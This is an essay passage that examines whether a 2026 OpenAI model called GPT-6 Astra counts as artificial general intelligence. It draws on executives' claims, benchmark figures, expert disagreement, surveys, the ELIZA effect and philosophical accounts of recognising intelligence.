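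He calls educated opinion "at the very least, divided", and lists eighteen abilities that an expert might look for in an intelligent machine. In January 2026, he saw no evidence that language models could plan their own actions, though he added in a note that they were improving almost daily and might already do some of the things on his list. By September, thousands of OpenAI's agents had developed a mathematical argument over 88 hours of work, which is hard to do without planning. An expert who uses such a list to deny that machines are intelligent should become less sure with each ability they acquire, but it would be arbitrary to pick one of the eighteen as decisive.

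### What Brockman and Huang claimed for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended his briefing on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 by telling reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he thought people might later date the creation of AGI to "about this model". But he also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*.

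He weakened his claim when reporters pressed him. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". According to Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, he also called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, adding that he personally thought it did. OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

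Brockman had been most precise in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold", without saying which. Supervaluationism allows this, since it can be true that some model was the first without being true of any particular model. Brockman was also referring to most people's thresholds rather than a single correct one. If those thresholds differ, people will date the arrival of AGI differently, some of them to before Astra.

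Jensen Huang seems to have been one of them. He runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI uses. A few days after the launch, he wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). But he had already announced in March that AGI had been achieved, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* notes. If he was right in March, Astra wasn't the model that achieved it. The same article quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour".

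Test results don't show an obvious boundary at Astra either. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model. The first three rows give OpenAI's own figures, and the last comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks in real software) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
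| AutomationBench (workflows across several programs) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of many tests) | 61 | 61 |

Astra also took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with Sol's 75, but Live Science reports that it did worse than Sol on some tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3 looks much more like a jump. Someone who thinks that learning unfamiliar games is central to intelligence could reasonably date AGI to September 2026, but nothing about that month would stand out to a person who relies on the overall index.

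### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. It began by acknowledging that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the comparison separates direct tests of Astra, results from earlier models, estimates, and abilities for which the Society found no comparable evidence.

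Astra has taken several of the newer tests, including ARC-AGI-3 and OSWorld. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. It is hard to judge from the last two scores whether Astra has general intelligence, because there is no agreement on what score on either test would be enough.

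The Society cites only earlier GPT models for two of the older proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by producing something that its designers can't explain. That may have been hard when programmers wrote every rule, but the designers of a large neural network can seldom explain in detail how it produced anything, so the test may now be too easy.

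Other proposals on the list need a body or a lot of time. In the Wozniak coffee test, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, and in the robot student test it has to enrol at a university and earn a degree. The scores that the Society quotes for Astra all come from work on a computer, so they are little evidence of whether it could pass either test.

The Society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is AGI. Diario TI rightly adds that a lack of testing is different from a proven lack of ability. But companies replace their models faster than anyone can test them. By December, a newer version of Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had both overtaken Astra's score on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. If this continues, researchers may eventually have good evidence for every ability on the list, but never all of it for the same model. People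 could then become confident that current models are generally intelligent without being able to name the first one that was.

### How experts replied

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". This objection is useful because it can be tested.

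Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", and she pointed out that what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. Another of OpenAI's descriptions, "generally smarter than humans", leaves open which humans and which tasks. She doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But that is a reason to withhold judgement, so it counts against confidently denying that Astra is AGI as much as it counts against Huang.

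Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri, analysts at the research firm Forrester, reached a more favourable verdict. According to Diario TI, they classify Astra as an early form of "competent AGI" because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. They admit that its learning lasts only for a single session, that it collaborates unreliably and that it needs close supervision. Walsh could accept all of this without changing his verdict. He and the analysts seem to differ mainly about how much ability a system needs to count as AGI.

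People who say that AGI has arrived should still expect to be contradicted, so Turing's prediction has not come true for that claim. It is closer to coming true for the weaker claim that machines think. ChatGPT has displayed the word "Thinking" while it prepares an answer, and few of its users complain.

### What surveys have asked

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This question was about whether a method would work in future, not whether any existing system was intelligent, though people often cite the result as evidence that experts don't think AGI is here. Someone could have answered "unlikely" because she expected AGI to need a new idea,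 then decided a year later that some company had found it.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can also make a large difference to the answers. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers should have been fairly close. Since wording can shift researchers' forecasts by 69 years, we shouldn't read much into a change of a few percentage points between surveys that ask different questions.

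In January 2025, Elon University surveyed 500 American adults who used language models. Of these, 49% thought the model they used was smarter than they were, including 26% who thought it was a lot smarter. This fits Rapaport's view that ordinary people already treat these programs as intelligent. However, the sample left out people who had tried a model and given up on it, and people who had never wanted to try one. Respondents may also have meant only that the model knew more facts than they did.

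A better survey would name a specific system, define "generally intelligent", and put the same question to researchers and the public every year. It would also ask those who said no what would change their minds. The yearly results could show any gradual change in researchers' opinion, which a single headline figure can't.

### How denial becomes harder by degrees

Anyone who denies that a machine is intelligent needs another explanation of its successes, and fewer are available than before. Stored answers and special-purpose programs no longer account for what the best systems do. The main remaining explanation is that language models recombine what they have read. That explanation now has to cover more, so the meaning of "recombination" is starting to broaden. Recombination that can prove a new theorem, learn an unfamiliar game and repair a spreadsheet is not very different from what we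 call reasoning in a person. A sceptic may still be right to insist on the difference, but now that the machines are better, she has to say what it is.

It also takes longer to find a task that exposes a gap. Suppose a critic chooses at random from tasks that an eight-year-old can do. If the machine fails one in ten of them, the critic will need ten attempts on average to find a failure. If it fails one in a thousand, he will need a thousand. A critic who knows the machine's weaknesses will find failures faster, but he will also need more attempts as those weaknesses disappear. Walsh may win his bet easily this year and with great difficulty in a few years' time. No particular number of failed attempts makes it unreasonable to keep looking.

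Growing reliance on a program also makes scepticism about its intelligence harder to sustain. If a manager says that a program has no intelligence, but lets it answer her letters, plan her week and handle whatever comes up while she is away, her colleagues may wonder whether she believes what she says. Leaving someone to handle unforeseen tasks makes sense only if we expect them to cope with a wide range of problems. She could reply that she checks everything the program does, but this becomes less convincing as she checks less.

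These pressures won't change everyone's mind at once, because people begin with different degrees of confidence and some want to see more abilities before they agree. Even if everyone responded reasonably to the evidence, we should expect agreement to grow over a long period, with no day on which the matter is settled.

### The ELIZA effect and the influence of habit

People may also come to agree for bad reasons. The tendency to treat a program as if it understood is called the ELIZA effect, after the 1960s chatbot. ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it, even though she had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program.

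Rapaport describes a conversation with ELIZA in which the user pretended to be Hamlet. Near the end, ELIZA repeated something the user had typed earlier, and it seemed so apt beside the later remarks that the user exclaimed, "How interesting! I never thought of that!" The insight was real, but it came entirely from the user. We react similarly to a short film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944, in which triangles and a circle move around a box. Most viewers see a bully chasing his victims, and it is hard to describe the film any other way.

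People responded like this to a few pages of rules, so their willingness to call a modern chatbot intelligent isn't strong evidence that it is. They may still be right, but the ELIZA effect would lead them to attribute understanding to a chatbot whether or not it had any, so we have to look elsewhere for evidence.

The standard for intelligence may also change. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova observes that people once saw knowing many facts as a hallmark of intelligence, and that encyclopaedias and the internet made this seem less important. People who work with machines every day might likewise come to value whatever the machines do well. They would then agree that the machines were intelligent partly because they had changed what they meant by "intelligent".

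Copying can produce agreement even if nobody's evidence changes. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a hundred people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The first person needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all hundred are rioting. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, nobody joins the first.

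Many people are willing to say in public that a machine thinks only if they don't expect to be contradicted, so two almost identical societies could end up with opposite opinions. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If one person judges and the other hundred copy that judgement, the group will be unanimous but right only 60% of the time.

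Commercial interest is another reason for caution. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia sells such chips, so Huang would have had a reason to welcome AGI even if Astra had been a modest improvement. He might well have said the same thing in either case, so his statement should hardly change anyone's estimate. Critics have interests too, such as protecting a reputation built on scepticism. The most informative opinions come from people who lose something by giving them, such as a well-known doubter who admits he was wrong.

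### Warranted agreement

Wikipedia is a more encouraging case. Rapaport recalls that people distrusted it at first because anyone could edit it, and came to trust it as readers found that the articles on subjects they knew were generally sound. There were also more formal checks. In 2005, *Nature* sent experts pairs of articles on 42 scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without telling them which was which. The experts found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in *Britannica*, though *Britannica* disputed the method. People had grown used to Wikipedia, but they also had evidence that would have been different if the articles had been bad.

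Agreement about bloodletting formed without such checks. European doctors relied on it for about two thousand years, and most of their patients thought it worked, because sick people often got better afterwards. In the 1830s, the French doctor Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled early with those bled late and found that bloodletting did far less good than almost everyone believed. Its long and widespread use had been poor evidence that it worked, because nobody would have noticed if it were useless.

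It therefore matters whether a growing consensus would have formed if the machines had been much less able. One way to find out is to see whether people's trust varies with the task. Users who let a model draft a contract but check every citation have probably learnt from its mistakes. Rapaport once asked Google about the actor David Alan Grier, and its AI summary described Grier as also being a professor of science policy. He was impressed until he discovered that two men have that name. A reader who didn't check would have trusted the summary as much as a true one.

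An experiment could test for habit more directly. Researchers could secretly give some regular users a much weaker model with the same manner, and ask everyone a month later how intelligent their assistant was. If both groups gave the same answer, their opinions would depend on manner and familiarity. If users of the weaker model became less impressed, and could say which tasks it had done badly, that would be a reason to take users' opinions seriously.

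### The expert panel that never ruled

Groups often settle a vague question by deciding who will answer it. In 2006, a few hundred members of the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Textbook publishers needed an answer, and most accepted the astronomers' definition, even though the vote revealed nothing new about Pluto.

The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in October 2025 was a procedure of this sort. Its confirmation that AGI had arrived would have ended OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft. The companies' announcement didn't name the experts or say how they would decide.

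The arrangement lasted six months, until the companies removed AGI from their contract in April 2026. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that no independent panel remains to declare AGI, and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft can now use OpenAI's models until 2032 however far the technology advances, and that OpenAI will share revenue until 2030, up to a limit. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". Microsoft preferred fixed dates to the risk that OpenAI would trigger the AGI clause.

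When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era about four months later, his statement had no effect under the contract, and nobody had to rule on whether he was right. OpenAI could no longer escape its obligations to Microsoft by announcing AGI, so there was one less reason to suspect his motives. But without contractual consequences, the best opportunity for a careful public answer was also gone. If Microsoft had accepted a verdict that cost it money, its agreement would have been far more persuasive than Huang's.

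A panel would still have had to choose a boundary, and its decision would have bound only the two companies. Its reasons would have been the main value to anyone else, because a bare "yes" would have shown only what some experts thought. If the panel had published the tests it used, the failures it found and the standard it applied, outsiders could have checked whether they agreed.

### Intelligence as something we recognise in one another

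On some accounts, being intelligent depends on how others respond, so it is partly a mistake to look for a fact behind their agreement. Rapaport compares judging a machine to judging a television cooking competition. The winner depends on the judges' tastes as well as the food, so a chef who serves blue cheese to a judge who hates it may lose to a worse cook. He adds that a dish must at least be edible, and allows that intelligence may have necessary features too.

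Rapaport also borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The likeness depends on the person looking at it, and Rapaport thinks the same is true of a language model's output. We admire the picture without concluding that the ant can draw, and if we were unsure, we could wait to see whether it traced another portrait. But people who call a machine intelligent usually expect it to do well again, and Rapaport's view leaves out that expectation.

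Intelligence doesn't disappear when people fail to recognise it. Phillis Wheatley, enslaved as a child by a Boston family, wrote poems that many white readers refused to believe were hers. Her 1773 book opened with a statement by eighteen prominent Bostonians that they believed she had written it. The statement changed what her readers were willing to accept, but she could write just as well before it.

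Other philosophers, following Hegel, emphasise *mutual* recognition. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, argues that to have thoughts is to take part in giving and asking for reasons, while keeping track of what others have committed themselves to. One could train a parrot to say "that's red" when it sees something red. The parrot would be reliable, but it wouldn't know that a red thing is coloured or that it can't also be green all over, and it couldn't defend or withdraw its remark. On this view, a machine must not only impress us but also be able to answer our objections and object when we are wrong.

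This kind of recognition could also grow without a deciding moment. A mathematician might begin by using a model to check her algebra, then ask it why a proof fails, and eventually give up a conjecture because the model has found a flaw in it. By then she is treating it as someone to argue with, although she may never have decided to. Models often produce false explanations of how they reached an answer, but this matters less than it seems, because she can check the flaw herself.

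OpenAI itself doesn't yet treat its models as full participants. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman says that people should remain accountable for the systems they build, and that the company thinks carefully about whether to describe AI as a person or a tool. A firm can blame an employee for bad advice, but if the advice comes from Astra, the firm has to blame whoever relied on it. The more natural reading seems to be that the firm hasn't given Astra an employee's responsibilities, which leaves open how intelligent it is. Someone who follows Brandom might instead conclude that Astra lacks something that thinking requires, but we can ask a brilliant twelve-year-old to explain her proof even though we don't hold her to contracts.
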